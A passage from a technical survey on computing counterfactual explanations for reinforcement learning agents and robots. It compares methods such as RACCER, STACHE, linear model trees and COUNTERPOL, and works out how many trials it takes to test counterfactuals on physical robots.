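Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method, in Frozen Lake and in a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent can shoot only from the dragon's row or column with nothing in between, and trees and walls in the middle column can grow back after the agent cuts them down. To score how reachable the GAN's altered states were, they searched for each one in a tree of the agent's possible futures and gave it 1, the worst score, if they did not find it. The GAN's average reachability score was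 0.98 in Frozen Lake and 1.0 in the dragon grid, while RACCER's was 0.13 and 0.15.

RACCER has an obvious advantage on measures it was built to minimise. Even so, when Gajcin repeated the comparison in her thesis, she found a sequence of actions connecting the GAN's states to the original in fewer than 5% of cases, even though the worlds had only 25 squares. RACCER also did at least as well as the GAN on similarity of features. This may be because one action in a grid world changes very little, so a state a few steps away will usually look similar.

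RACCER found a counterfactual for 75% of the questions in the dragon world and 81% in Frozen Lake. The GAN always produced a state, but the agent took the requested action in only 58% of those states in the dragon world and 46% in Frozen Lake. Most of RACCER's failures were justified, because the question concerned an action that a well-trained agent would never take, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. This was true of 80 of the 123 failures in the dragon world and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake. Gajcin and Dusparic also ran a user study, whose results belong with the other evidence on whether explanations help people.

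### Looking forwards and backwards

The tree search takes 27 to 44 seconds per explanation in the two grid worlds, but about an hour in simulations of a farm and of highway driving. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. There are 7,776 possible sequences of five actions when the agent has six actions to choose from, and almost a trillion when it has 250.

Gajcin therefore developed two variants that use an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, to improve whole sequences instead of extending them one action at a time. The algorithm starts with 24 sequences. In each of 25 generations, it creates new sequences by combining parts of existing ones and changing some actions at random. It then runs each sequence ten times, scores it on the three measures, and records any states the sequence reaches in which the policy picks a′.

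When choosing which sequences to keep, the algorithm favours those that no other sequence dominates. One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. When too many qualify, the algorithm keeps those that differ most from the rest. Because it doesn't add the three scores together, there are no weights to choose, and the method can return several explanations, such as a short but risky route and a longer, safer one.

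The two variants differ in where the sequences start. RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and looks for what could change from now on so that the agent would choose a′. RACCER-Rewind goes back k steps and replaces the agent's recent actions to find what should have been different in the past. Suppose the agent in the dragon world moves up and someone asks why it didn't shoot. An Advance explanation might be that the agent will shoot after cutting down the tree in front of it. A Rewind explanation might be that the agent would be shooting now if it had gone round the tree two moves ago. Rewind measures a sequence's length from the first action that differs from what the agent did, so changing only the last two of five actions gives a length of two.

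Rewind explains a change of decision but does not show what would have happened on the recorded run. Its simulations draw new random events each time, so the altered state may result as much from a tree failing to grow back as from the different actions. *ACTER*, which uses a similar backward search to find ways of avoiding failures, applies a stricter test. It counts a sequence of actions as valid only if the sequence avoids the failure under the same random events as the original run, and it separately estimates how often the sequence would work under other random events.

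Both evolutionary variants needed about 3 seconds per explanation in Frozen Lake, under 7 seconds in the dragon world, 84 to 99 seconds on the farm and about eight minutes on the highway. The route led to the requested decision in about 80% of simulations on the highway but only 25–28% on the farm, where the weather is random. Fidelity was low everywhere. Gajcin does not find this surprising, because reaching a state where the agent decides differently often requires actions that the agent rates as inferior. Finding a different decision therefore conflicts to some extent with staying close to the agent's usual behaviour.

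### Ignoring reachability on purpose

Unreachable states can still reveal faults in a policy, and Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, include them in their search. Their method describes a state as a list of factors, which are either numerical, such as a position on a grid, or categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |sⱼ − s′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ

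Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. STACHE starts from the factual state and queries the policy at every neighbour. If the action is the same as in the factual state, it goes on to that neighbour's own neighbours. If the action differs, it records the state as a counterfactual and does not search beyond it. The states with the same action form the robustness region, and the recorded states closest to the factual state are the minimal counterfactuals.

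The search is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual as long as every combination of factor values is allowed. Every earlier state on a shortest path to that counterfactual is closer to the start, so the agent must still choose its original action there, and the search cannot stop early. RACCER and the image methods do not offer this guarantee. What counts as "minimal" still depends on the chosen factors and on treating one square of movement as equal to one change of colour.

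The robustness region adds information that a single counterfactual lacks. Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a grid task in which a taxi collects a passenger at one landmark and delivers them to another. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, a fully trained agent picked the passenger up, and the region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action. When the passenger was elsewhere, the trained agent went south, and the region contained 125 states. In the same situation, a half-trained agent went north, away from the passenger, and its region contained only the original state.

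A small region can therefore mean either precision or confusion. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a two-state region in another grid task as a sign of a brittle policy, because shifting the agent by a cell or turning it makes it stop moving forward. That interpretation seems reasonable for an agent in an empty room, but the same behavior would be desirable at the edge of a cliff.

The altered states in the region are all semifactuals. The semifactual methods of Gajcin and colleagues, SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind, search through sequences of actions, as the corresponding RACCER variants do. They look for routes that are likely to change the decision or involve unlikely events, because "even if there had been a drought" is a stronger argument than "even if the weather had been the same". STACHE cannot identify unlikely events because it never uses the task's transition function. Elashkin and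 Grumberg state that there may be no sequence of moves from the original state to the altered ones. For example, the taxi cannot change the passenger's destination, but changing it in the altered state shows whether the policy depends on it.

The method needs many queries to be exact. If a state has 38 whole-number features, there are 76 states at distance 1 from it, 2,888 at distance 2 and 73,188 at distance 3, ignoring any limits on the features' values. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops after finding all the nearest counterfactuals, but this saves queries only if they are close to the original state. The method also requires discrete, meaningful factors, so it does not apply directly to images or continuous sensor readings.

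### A comparison on a bike-sharing task

In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* introduced EARL, a Python library that gives GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER a common interface. The paper compares them in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme, reduced to five stations. The agent sees 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. It chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. Its reward falls sharply with every shortage and slightly with every bike moved.

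The team ran the agent and, from the 306 states it encountered, selected the 100 where the best and worst actions differed most. For each one, they used each method to look for a state in which the agent would act differently. They wrote a version of GANterfactual-RL that works on lists of features instead of images.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
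| States with an explanation | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | about 5 × 10⁴ s | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | 0.0007 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GAN takes about 14 hours to train, so a developer who needs fewer than about 1,400 explanations will get them sooner from RACCER-Advance. Once trained, however, the GAN produces each explanation immediately, which helps when someone is waiting. If the policy changes, the GAN needs retraining because it learned from the old policy's choices.

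A state counted as plausible if it met three conditions: no station held more bikes than its capacity, lent out more than its capacity, or had a shortage as large as its capacity. RACCER's states always meet these conditions because they come from the running simulation. The GAN's 82% probably overstates the share of its states that are plausible, because a state can meet all three conditions and still be impossible, for example if bikes appear from nowhere.

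The equal coverage of 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the team accepted any change of action. There are 250 possible actions, and sending nine bikes instead of ten counts as a different one. In an earlier, harder test on the same simulation, Gajcin required each method to find a state that led to a particular action, drawn from the four that the agent used most. Advance and Rewind still found a counterfactual every time, but always at the maximum distance of five steps and with a stochastic certainty of 0.00, which means that the sequences reached the requested action by luck and almost never did so again when she repeated them. The EARL comparison did not measure length, fidelity or certainty, so it does not show whether the methods avoid this problem when any change of action counts.

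The explanations are also not easy to read. Even the tree search, which changed the fewest features, altered about 12 of the 38 on average. RACCER has no term for sparsity, and in a busy system many features change over a few time steps whatever the agent does.

### What the search needs from the environment

These methods need very different kinds of access. GANterfactual-RL learns from recorded states and actions, and STACHE only needs to query the policy. RACCER needs the policy, its action probabilities or Q-values, and an environment that can be set to any state and run repeatedly. With the settings in Gajcin's thesis, an evolutionary search makes about 6,000 short runs for a single explanation (24 sequences, 25 generations and ten runs each). The tree search in the dragon world makes at least 18,000, since each of its 300 rounds tries six actions and tests each one ten times.

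All these runs must begin from the same state, and few simulators support this by default. The bike-sharing simulation did not, so the EARL team added a function that sets it to a chosen intermediate state. They also had to ensure that the agent received observations in the same format after a reset as during normal operation. Otherwise a difference in format could change the decision, and the explanation would attribute the change to the bikes. Robot simulators have further requirements, such as control over individual physical conditions.

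Rewind also needs the full state from several steps earlier. A simulator can save that state, but a robot's log contains only observations, from which someone would have to reconstruct the position of every relevant object. *ACTER* suggests that a model built from simulations or recorded data could replace an unavailable environment. The search would then find states that are reachable in the model, but the real agent might not be able to reach them.

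## How are counterfactuals computed for continuous states and motor commands?

Agents in games mostly choose from a short list of actions, such as moving left or shooting. A robot's policy usually outputs continuous quantities, such as forces, torques or steering angles. The definition of a counterfactual used for games, the closest input x′ with π(x′) ≠ π(x), does not work for continuous outputs.

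Suppose the corridor robot's policy sets a speed instead of deciding whether to stop. The robot drives at 0.30 m/s when the sensor reads 0.60 m, and would drive at 0.298 m/s if it read 0.599 m. Any smaller change in the reading would also change the speed, so there is no smallest change that produces a different action. The explanation "I would have driven 0.002 m/s slower had the obstacle been a millimetre closer" is true but uninformative.

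### When does a command count as different?

The obvious repair is to require the output to change by at least some threshold ε:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ ε

Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, warn that the explanation can then depend heavily on the threshold ε. Suppose the robot slows steadily from 0.30 m/s when the obstacle is 0.60 m away to 0.20 m/s at 0.55 m, holds that speed until the obstacle is 0.30 m away, and then slows again. If the obstacle is now 0.60 m away, a threshold of 0.10 m/s gives a counterfactual in which it is 0.05 m closer, but raising the threshold to 0.11 m/s puts it more than 0.30 m closer. The problem itself does not determine which threshold the user should choose.

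Spooner and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a score that is highest when the output changes by a preferred amount w:

ρ = z² exp(−z²), where z = (f(x′) − f(x)) / w

With w set to 0.11 m/s, moving the obstacle 0.05 m closer changes the speed by 0.10 m/s and scores 98% of the maximum. A search that allows scores slightly below the maximum will still accept this move, so a slight change in w no longer changes the answer abruptly. But the user still has to choose w.

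The user can also specify a target output instead of asking only for a different one. *counterfactuals* (2023) describes a package for the statistics language R that accepts any range of desired outputs. One of its methods returns the recorded data points closest to the original among those with predictions in that range. A question such as "Why did the robot not slow down to between 0.10 and 0.15 m/s?" has a definite answer, but the user must already have an alternative in mind to ask it.

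Most robots also have several outputs in different units. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, describe a simulated vessel whose three thrusters take five commands: the force (−70 to 100 kN) and angle (−90° to 90°) of each rear thruster, and the force of the front thruster (−50 to 50 kN). A change in kilonewtons is hard to compare with a change in degrees, just as changes to inputs in different units are hard to compare.

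### Searching a tree of linear formulas

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues computed counterfactuals for this vessel in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022). The agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to dock the vessel from up to 400 m away. It receives eight features: the berth's position relative to the vessel (two numbers), the heading error, three velocities, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. They also tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a hinged rod that another trained network must balance upright with a single motor command. Both tasks are simulated, and the docking task uses a model of Trondheim harbour.

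The method uses a linear model tree as a surrogate model. Each branch of the tree compares one feature with a threshold, for instance whether the nearest obstacle is less than 20 m away. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a linear function, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The tree therefore divides the possible inputs into box-shaped regions and imitates the network with a different linear function in each. The search has five steps:

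1. Find the leaf whose region contains the factual state x.
2. Order the leaves by closeness, which means counting the branch points on the way to each of them from the leaf that contains x.
3. In the closest leaf, find the best altered input x′ within the leaf's region.
4. Give x′ to the real network and report the command it returns.
5. Move on to the next leaf, until there are as many explanations as the user wants.

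Step 3 solves an optimisation problem:

minimise |x − x′| − (y − y′)² + number of features changed

Here y is the original command and y′ is the tree's command for x′. The best x′ combines a small change to the input, a large change to the command and few altered features. It must also respect the leaf's boundaries and any known limits on inputs and outputs. If the user asks about a particular command Y, the middle term becomes + (Y − y′)², which draws y′ towards Y, and the method also counts how many outputs change. (The paper prints minus signs before the counts and before (Y − y′)², which would reward the opposite of what its text describes.)

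This objective replaces the threshold with a trade-off, and Gjærum and colleagues call its tuning crucial. With a single input feature, the penalty for moving away from x grows linearly, while the reward for a different command grows with the square of the difference. The best point is therefore always x itself or an end of the permitted range, so the size of the reported change can depend on where the tree splits as well as on the network.

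The explanation is true of the policy because the real network supplies the final command. Samadi and colleagues could reject a counterfactual when the agent's action did not match the surrogate's. Continuous commands hardly ever match exactly, so Gjærum and colleagues report the command the network returns. If the tree is inaccurate near x′, that command may be far from the Y the user asked about.

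x′ also may not be the closest valid counterfactual. The search order relies on similar regions being near each other in the tree, but two almost identical states on either side of the first split are as far apart in the tree as any two states can be. The search may therefore reach the neighbouring region late or not at all.

The method is fast because it never runs the task. On a laptop processor, an explanation took an average of 0.21 s for the pendulum, whose tree has 220 leaves, and 0.036 s for the vessel, whose tree has 312, measured over 250 states. Ordering the leaves was the slowest step, but tree size alone cannot explain the difference, since explanations from the larger tree were about six times faster. Both times are short enough to produce explanations while the robot is working. The explanations cover only changes in the decision, not whether the vessel would have docked.

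The explanations for the vessel are also hard to read. Gjærum and colleagues found it easier to present one as a table of changes to the state and commands than to describe it in words.

### States that physics rules out

A counterfactual explanation can give a loan applicant advice to act on, such as saving more, but Gjærum and colleagues argue that this kind of usefulness makes little sense for a robot's state. They ask instead whether the counterfactual state and command are physically possible, which is part of plausibility. A search can easily violate this condition, as the pendulum shows.

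The pendulum's network receives the rod's angular velocity and the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its tip, x and y. Suppose the rod is 1 m long and its tip is at x = 0.6, y = 0.8. A sparse counterfactual might change only x, to 0.5. The tip would then be √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94 m from the hinge, which is impossible because the rod is rigid. If y stays at 0.8, the only other possible value of x is −0.6, the mirror image. The network still returns a command for the impossible state, so querying it does not reveal the error.

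One remedy is to describe the rod by its angle instead of its coordinates. The tip at (0.6, 0.8) leans 36.9° from upright. Reducing the lean to 30° changes one feature and moves the tip to (0.50, 0.87), which is still on the circle. When Gjærum and colleagues rebuilt the tree with the angle and angular velocity as its features, every counterfactual was feasible.

The other remedy is to keep the coordinates and add the constraint x² + y² = L² to the optimisation, where L is the length of the rod. (The paper has L instead of L², which makes no difference when the rod has length 1.) The search can then return only points on the circle, but the constraint is curved, which limits the choice of solvers and can make the problem harder. Gjærum and colleagues report results only for the angle.

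Both remedies require someone to know how the features depend on each other, which is much harder to work out for the vessel. The position of the berth and the direction of the nearest obstacle are measured from the vessel's point of view, so turning a stationary vessel on the spot changes four of the eight features. Changing only the distance to the nearest obstacle would usually require a different harbour, because the vessel's position and heading determine how far it is from the quay. A sparse change in the network's features may therefore be complicated or impossible to carry out, and a simple manoeuvre may change many of them.

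### Finding a better sequence of commands

The tree explains one command at a time, but docking a vessel safely depends on a long series of them. Saulières found six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. Dong, Zhang and Feng extended this approach to continuous actions in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*. They ask which similar sequence of commands would have earned a higher return.

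Let τ be a recorded run with actions a₀ to aₙ and return G(τ), here the plain sum of the rewards. A counterfactual run τ′ begins in the same state and uses actions a′₀ to a′ₙ. The distance between the two sequences is

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. D measures relative change. In the paper's main example, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units adds almost 1 to the distance, while raising one from 0.30 to 0.33 adds only about 0.1. If the original dose was zero, even a tiny dose adds a lot, because the formula divides the change by δ alone.

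The aim is to minimise D subject to G(τ′) > G(τ). Any improvement satisfies this condition, however slight, so changing one dose by a hair will often be enough, and changing it by half a hair will be too. In practice the team solved a softer version, which weighs the return against the distance:

maximise G(τ′) − λD

In the paper's illustration, the agent doses a patient for an hour and earns a return of 12.8. The best alternative earns 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. With λ = 1, the value used in the insulin experiments, this alternative would score 12.57, which is less than the 12.8 for leaving every dose unchanged. The alternative scores higher only if λ is below about 0.8. The choice of λ therefore affects the explanation much as the choice of threshold does for a single command.

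The team assumed that nobody has a formula for how the patient responds, so they could not optimise the doses directly. Instead, they trained a new policy with TD3, an established algorithm for continuous actions. In each round, the algorithm picks a recorded run, restarts the simulator from that run's first state and lets the new policy act, with some random variation. The policy receives the ordinary rewards and, at the last step, a penalty of λD. In AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong acknowledges that this sparse signal may limit the feedback during training. The penalty does not identify which of the 20 doses deviated too much. However, a single trained policy can produce alternatives for many runs, including new ones.

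Users can also fix the action in certain states. For example, a doctor might insist on 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The simulator then applies this rule in those states, and the new policy chooses actions only in the others. The team compared three versions of the method with a baseline that reran the original policy. The second task was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft uses its engines to land on a pad. The table gives the share of test runs for which at least one of a fixed number of new runs earned a higher return.

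| | Insulin, one patient | Insulin, several patients | Lander, one setting | Lander, varied gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy everywhere | 53% | 44% | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy in the fixed states | 47% | 40% | 65% | 54% |
| Constant command in the fixed states | 53% | 48% | 31% | 42% |
| Original policy run again | 44% | 39% | 61% | 50% |

In the bottom row, running the old policy again without any counterfactual commands beat the recorded run in 39–61% of cases, so a higher return is weak evidence that the new commands caused the improvement. The gain over this baseline is clear for the lander but small for insulin, where each test set contained only 18 runs. The constant command did badly in the lander because it set both engine controls to zero whenever the craft was moving slowly sideways.

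The team also checked whether the extra return justified the extra distance. For example, if the new method gained twice as much return as the baseline, its actions had to be less than twice as far from the original. The version with the new policy everywhere met this test in 67% and 86% of the insulin cases, and in 38% and 94% of the lander cases. The 38% is for the lander with a single setting, where the new policy often found improvements, but usually with actions disproportionately far from the original.

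As with RACCER-Rewind, each new run draws its own chance events. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, instead ask what would have happened on the recorded run if the actions had been different. Their causal model recovers the chance events from the recorded states, so the same events can be replayed with other actions. Under a smoothness condition on how the states evolve, their search is guaranteed to find the best sequence, although in general it can't be expected to find it quickly. The method handles continuous states but requires discrete actions, so it is better suited to choosing among a few treatments than to choosing a motor torque.

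### Changing the policy itself

COUNTERPOL alters neither the state nor a particular sequence of actions. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask for the smallest change to the policy that would raise or lower its average return to a chosen level:

minimise |J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the policy's average return, R is the target return, and the KL term measures how much the action probabilities of the new policy π differ from those of the original π₀. The method runs the current policy several times, estimates its return, adjusts the network slightly and repeats. In a simulated two-legged walker, the original policy knelt on its right leg and strode with the left. With a higher target, the walker moved upright and faster, and with a lower one it knelt more and dragged itself along. Deshmukh and colleagues also came close to their targets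 in four other simulated tasks. For one pendulum policy with an average return of −854, they aimed for −500 and reached −508.

"Smallest" is a loose description here. The KL term kept the policy too close to the original to reach distant targets, so the method regularly replaces π₀ with the current policy and measures the next changes from there. This limits the change at each stage but not the total change. The weight k also ranged from 1 to 100,000 across the five tasks. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that when the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to a common family of training algorithms, so the counterfactual policy is then what more training would produce. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, add that several equally small changes may exist, and that someone still has to inspect the new policy to learn anything from it. They propose replacing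 the return with a measure of one behaviour, such as how sharply a robot's commands jump from one observation to the next. This would avoid having to run the task, but they have not implemented it.

### Asking in plain language

A plant operator is more likely to ask for "gentler" control than to specify a distance function. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn such questions into simulated runs. One model chooses the right tool for the question, three others write, check and debug any code it needs, and a fifth explains the result. Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks by setting the voltages of two pumps, also in simulation. It handles three kinds of request:

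- A particular command, such as holding pump 1 at 2.5 V for a certain time.
- A style of behaviour, such as "more conservative". The system moves each new command only a fraction α of the way from the previous new command to the agent's original one. If the pump is at 2 V, the agent's command is 4 V and α is 0.3, the new command is 2.6 V. An α above 1 makes the control more aggressive.
- A different policy, such as a simple on-off controller, for which the system writes the code.

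With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt, the system matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation. In one case, the water level in a tank first moved the wrong way after the target changed, and the user asked what the opposite commands would have done. In simulation, those commands reduced the problem in that tank but worsened it in another, making control worse overall.

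In all of these runs, the user has to propose the alternative, and the system shows its consequences without searching for the smallest change. Kim and colleagues suggest that a later version could start from a desired result and work out the commands that would achieve it. Like the present version, it would need a simulation of the plant, which they acknowledge is not always available in practice.

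## What does it cost to test a counterfactual on the physical robot?

Testing whether the robot would have decided differently takes only a query to its policy, which runs in a fraction of a second. Testing whether the outcome would have been different means running the robot itself, unless a simulation of it is available. Suppose a robot arm tries to lift a cup and drops it. To find out whether it would have held on if the cup had been turned by 20°, someone has to turn the cup, run the arm, record the result and put everything back. They have to repeat this many times, both with and without the turn, to rule out luck.

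This rules out methods that rely on large numbers of simulated runs. One evolutionary RACCER search uses about 6,000 runs, which would take about 100 hours on a robot that needed only a minute for each run and reset.

Querying the policy first, and running the robot only for changes that alter its decision, would miss changes that don't appear in the policy's input. A wet cup may look the same as a dry one in the camera image, so the policy sends the same commands and the cup slips.

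### Counting the trials

The number of trials depends mainly on how much the change affects the success rate. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, a standard formula gives the number of trials needed in each condition:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For success rates of 80% and 50%, n is 38.5, so each condition needs 39 trials. At an assumed three minutes per trial, testing one candidate change against its baseline takes about four hours. The table also shows the time for 20 candidate changes that share one baseline.

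| Success rates | Trials per condition | One candidate and baseline | Twenty candidates and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 15 | 1.5 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% and 50% | 39 | 4 hours | 41 hours |
| 80% and 70% | 294 | 29 hours | 309 hours |

Three minutes per run is a realistic figure. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy trained on human demonstrations, took more than 2,500 runs and 100 hours of labour, or roughly 2.4 minutes of labour per run. At three minutes each, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's 360 stacking trials would take 18 hours, and the Gemini Robotics team's 1,600 trials would take 80 hours.

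The last column of the table is too optimistic if someone tests all 20 candidates and presents whichever one worked. With a 5% error rate for each comparison, an average of one in 20 useless changes will appear to matter. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by 20, which raises the 39 trials to 74 and the 41 hours to about 78.

The order of the trials matters too. If all the baseline runs are in the morning and all the altered ones in the afternoon, a worn gripper or a change in the light could produce a difference that has nothing to do with the cup. Alternating between the two conditions guards against this, but somebody has to rearrange the scene after every trial.

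### Stopping early and choosing what to test

A large effect is often obvious after the first few trials. But an ordinary statistical test shouldn't be repeated after every trial until it finds a difference, because each test is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that allows repeated checks. The user sets a maximum number of trials and an overall error rate, and STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials. With a maximum of 50 trials per condition and an error rate of 5%, each new pair of trials may add 0.1 percentage points of error. A precomputed table lists the combinations of successes at which the user can stop.

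One of their experiments has the same form as a test of a counterfactual, because it compared one policy in two versions of a scene. A two-armed robot, trained on human demonstrations, cleaned up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, and in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The team ran 50 trials per scene, but STEP needed only 8 to 13 to detect the difference, depending on the maximum set beforehand. At three minutes a trial, stopping after 8 would have cut the time for both scenes from five hours to 48 minutes. However, the result does not give a sparse explanation, because the towel and the mug changed together. Finding out whether the mug's height alone mattered would take further trials.

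Early stopping helps much less with small effects. In another experiment, one policy was tested on putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects present in either 20% or 40% of trials. It succeeded 59% of the time in one setting and 68% in the other, and STEP was still inconclusive after 100 trials in each. If those were the true rates, the formula above would require about 450 trials per setting.

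Partial credit extracts more information from each trial. An arm that grips the cup and then drops it has done better than one that never reaches it, but a pass-or-fail score treats them alike. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test for scores between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

Xₙ₊₁ = (1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀)) Xₙ

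Here r₁ and r₀ are the two scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test adjusts using earlier trials. If ξ stays at 0.5, a pair in which the altered condition scores 1 and the baseline scores 0 multiplies X by 1.5. The opposite result halves X, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The test stops when X reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins. If the altered condition is no better than the baseline, X does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the user can check the result after every trial.

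The team applied several tests to recorded hardware trials from five tasks, with 50 trials for each of two policies per task. With pass-or-fail scores, STEP would have needed 376 of the 500 trials. With partial credit, the new test would have needed 286, which is 43% fewer than the full 500. However, a higher partial score means that the robot would have got further with the task, not necessarily that it would have finished.

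A tester with many candidates can also save trials by choosing carefully which to run next. *AnyRank* (2026) combines early stopping with adaptive sampling to rank several policies at once. It moves the permitted error between comparisons instead of dividing it equally. The same approach could in principle rank altered scenes instead of policies.

If the candidates lie on a scale, there is a simpler way to save time. Suppose they are 20 angles of the cup, and the success rate rises steadily with the angle. Testing the middle angle, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finds the smallest sufficient turn in at most five comparisons. With 39 trials per angle and one shared baseline, that takes about 12 hours, compared with 41 for testing every angle. One wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half, so it may be worth running extra trials for the early comparisons.

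### Letting the robot reset the scene

Most of the labour in these trials is watching the robot and putting objects back. Zhou and colleagues automated both tasks for a small robot arm. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 1,000 images to recognise success, and trained a second policy on about 100 demonstrations to return the objects to their starting positions. Setting up a new task took one to three hours of human work. The arm then ran about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed a person only three times.

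That is 2.9 minutes per trial, so the automated arm is no faster than the assumed human pace, but it works through the night. It could complete the 819 trials for 20 candidates and a baseline in under two days, needing an operator's help about five times. To protect the equipment, software confines the arm to a safe region, restarts motors that fail after a collision, and alerts an operator if repeated recovery attempts fail. This protection matters even more for counterfactuals about failure, because confirming that a change would have caused a collision may require causing one.

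Longer tasks are harder to reset because they can fail in many more ways. A robot that should open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close it may stop with the drawer open, the lemon in the drawer, or the lemon on the table. In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot short skills, such as closing the drawer, and had a language model choose which to use, and in what order, to reset the scene. They tested the system on four tasks, using policies trained by imitation, and compared it with resetting by hand.

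| Over 100 trials | Manual reset | Automated reset |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that needed a person | 100 | 25 |
| Operator time | 88 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Time per trial cycle | 53 seconds | 121 seconds |

The automated system therefore saves 72% of the operator's time but takes more than twice as long overall. It restored the scene in 76% of trials, and its check of whether it had succeeded was correct 91% of the time. Some of the remaining errors are a serious problem for a counterfactual test, because if the system wrongly accepts a reset, the next trial starts from a scene that belongs to neither condition.

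These systems are also difficult to use for counterfactuals because they restore a scene to its usual starting condition, while a counterfactual test needs an unusual one as well. Jiang and colleagues describe the target by relations such as "the lemon is on the plate" and let the exact positions vary. That could work for testing what would have happened had the lemon been on the table, if the robot has a skill for putting it there, but not for testing the effect of moving the plate by 3 cm, because its position might normally vary by that much between resets.

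### Why two physical runs never match exactly

A same-run counterfactual concerns one recorded run, with its hidden conditions and chance events held fixed. Repeated trials on a physical robot cannot settle it, because nobody can reproduce all of these exactly. In a new trial, the cup will be a fraction of a millimetre from where it was, the motors slightly warmer, and the grip a little different.

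*FactoryBench* (2026) is the most direct attempt to come close to testing a counterfactual on a physical robot. It is a set of questions that test whether language models understand sensor data from industrial robots. Some of the questions are counterfactual, such as what position a joint would have been in if the arm had hit a foam object at a certain moment. To get the answers, the team recorded pairs of runs on two industrial arms, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10. A fixed script controlled the arms, so there was no learned policy or decision to explain, and the pairs show only the physical consequences of a change.

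The procedure has four steps:

1. Record a baseline run without a fault.
2. Repeat the task three to five times with the same object position, load, controller settings and scripted path, and introduce the fault at the same chosen moment t in each run.
3. Compare each faulty run with the baseline, using only the sensor readings from before t.
4. Keep the faulty run that matches best and discard the others.

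Step 3 used a distance called the signature kernel MMD, which compares whole multichannel recordings and is sensitive to the order of events. If two runs were almost identical until t, the fault probably explains most of the difference afterwards. The dataset contains 291 such pairs, which would have taken between 1,164 and 1,746 runs at four to six runs each. It has only 2,939 counterfactual questions, compared with 40,226 about faults that really happened, because each pair takes so many runs to record.

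*FactoryBench* describes the result as an approximation because two real runs cannot share an identical state before the fault. Even when the sensor traces match closely, the runs might differ in ways the sensors do not detect before contact, such as a slight difference in the foam's angle. Matching the runs up to t also does not control chance events after t. The dataset keeps only one baseline and one faulty run in each group, so a pair cannot show how much two fault-free runs would have differed. Measuring that difference would require recording a second baseline run.

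The error also affects the benchmark's scores, since a model could answer correctly for the original run and still lose marks because the reference answer comes from a slightly different run. A robotics expert with analysis software scored 96% on questions about the robot's current state and 98% on questions about faults, but only 62.5% on ten counterfactual questions. The team attributes the drop to a lack of suitable tools for counterfactual predictions. Imperfect pairs could also account for part of it.

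A simulator can restart from exactly the same state, but it also has to reproduce the physics. When the team replayed 1,155 of the UR3's runs in simulation, the tool's simulated position differed from its real position by 13 mm on average.

### What cheaper data can replace

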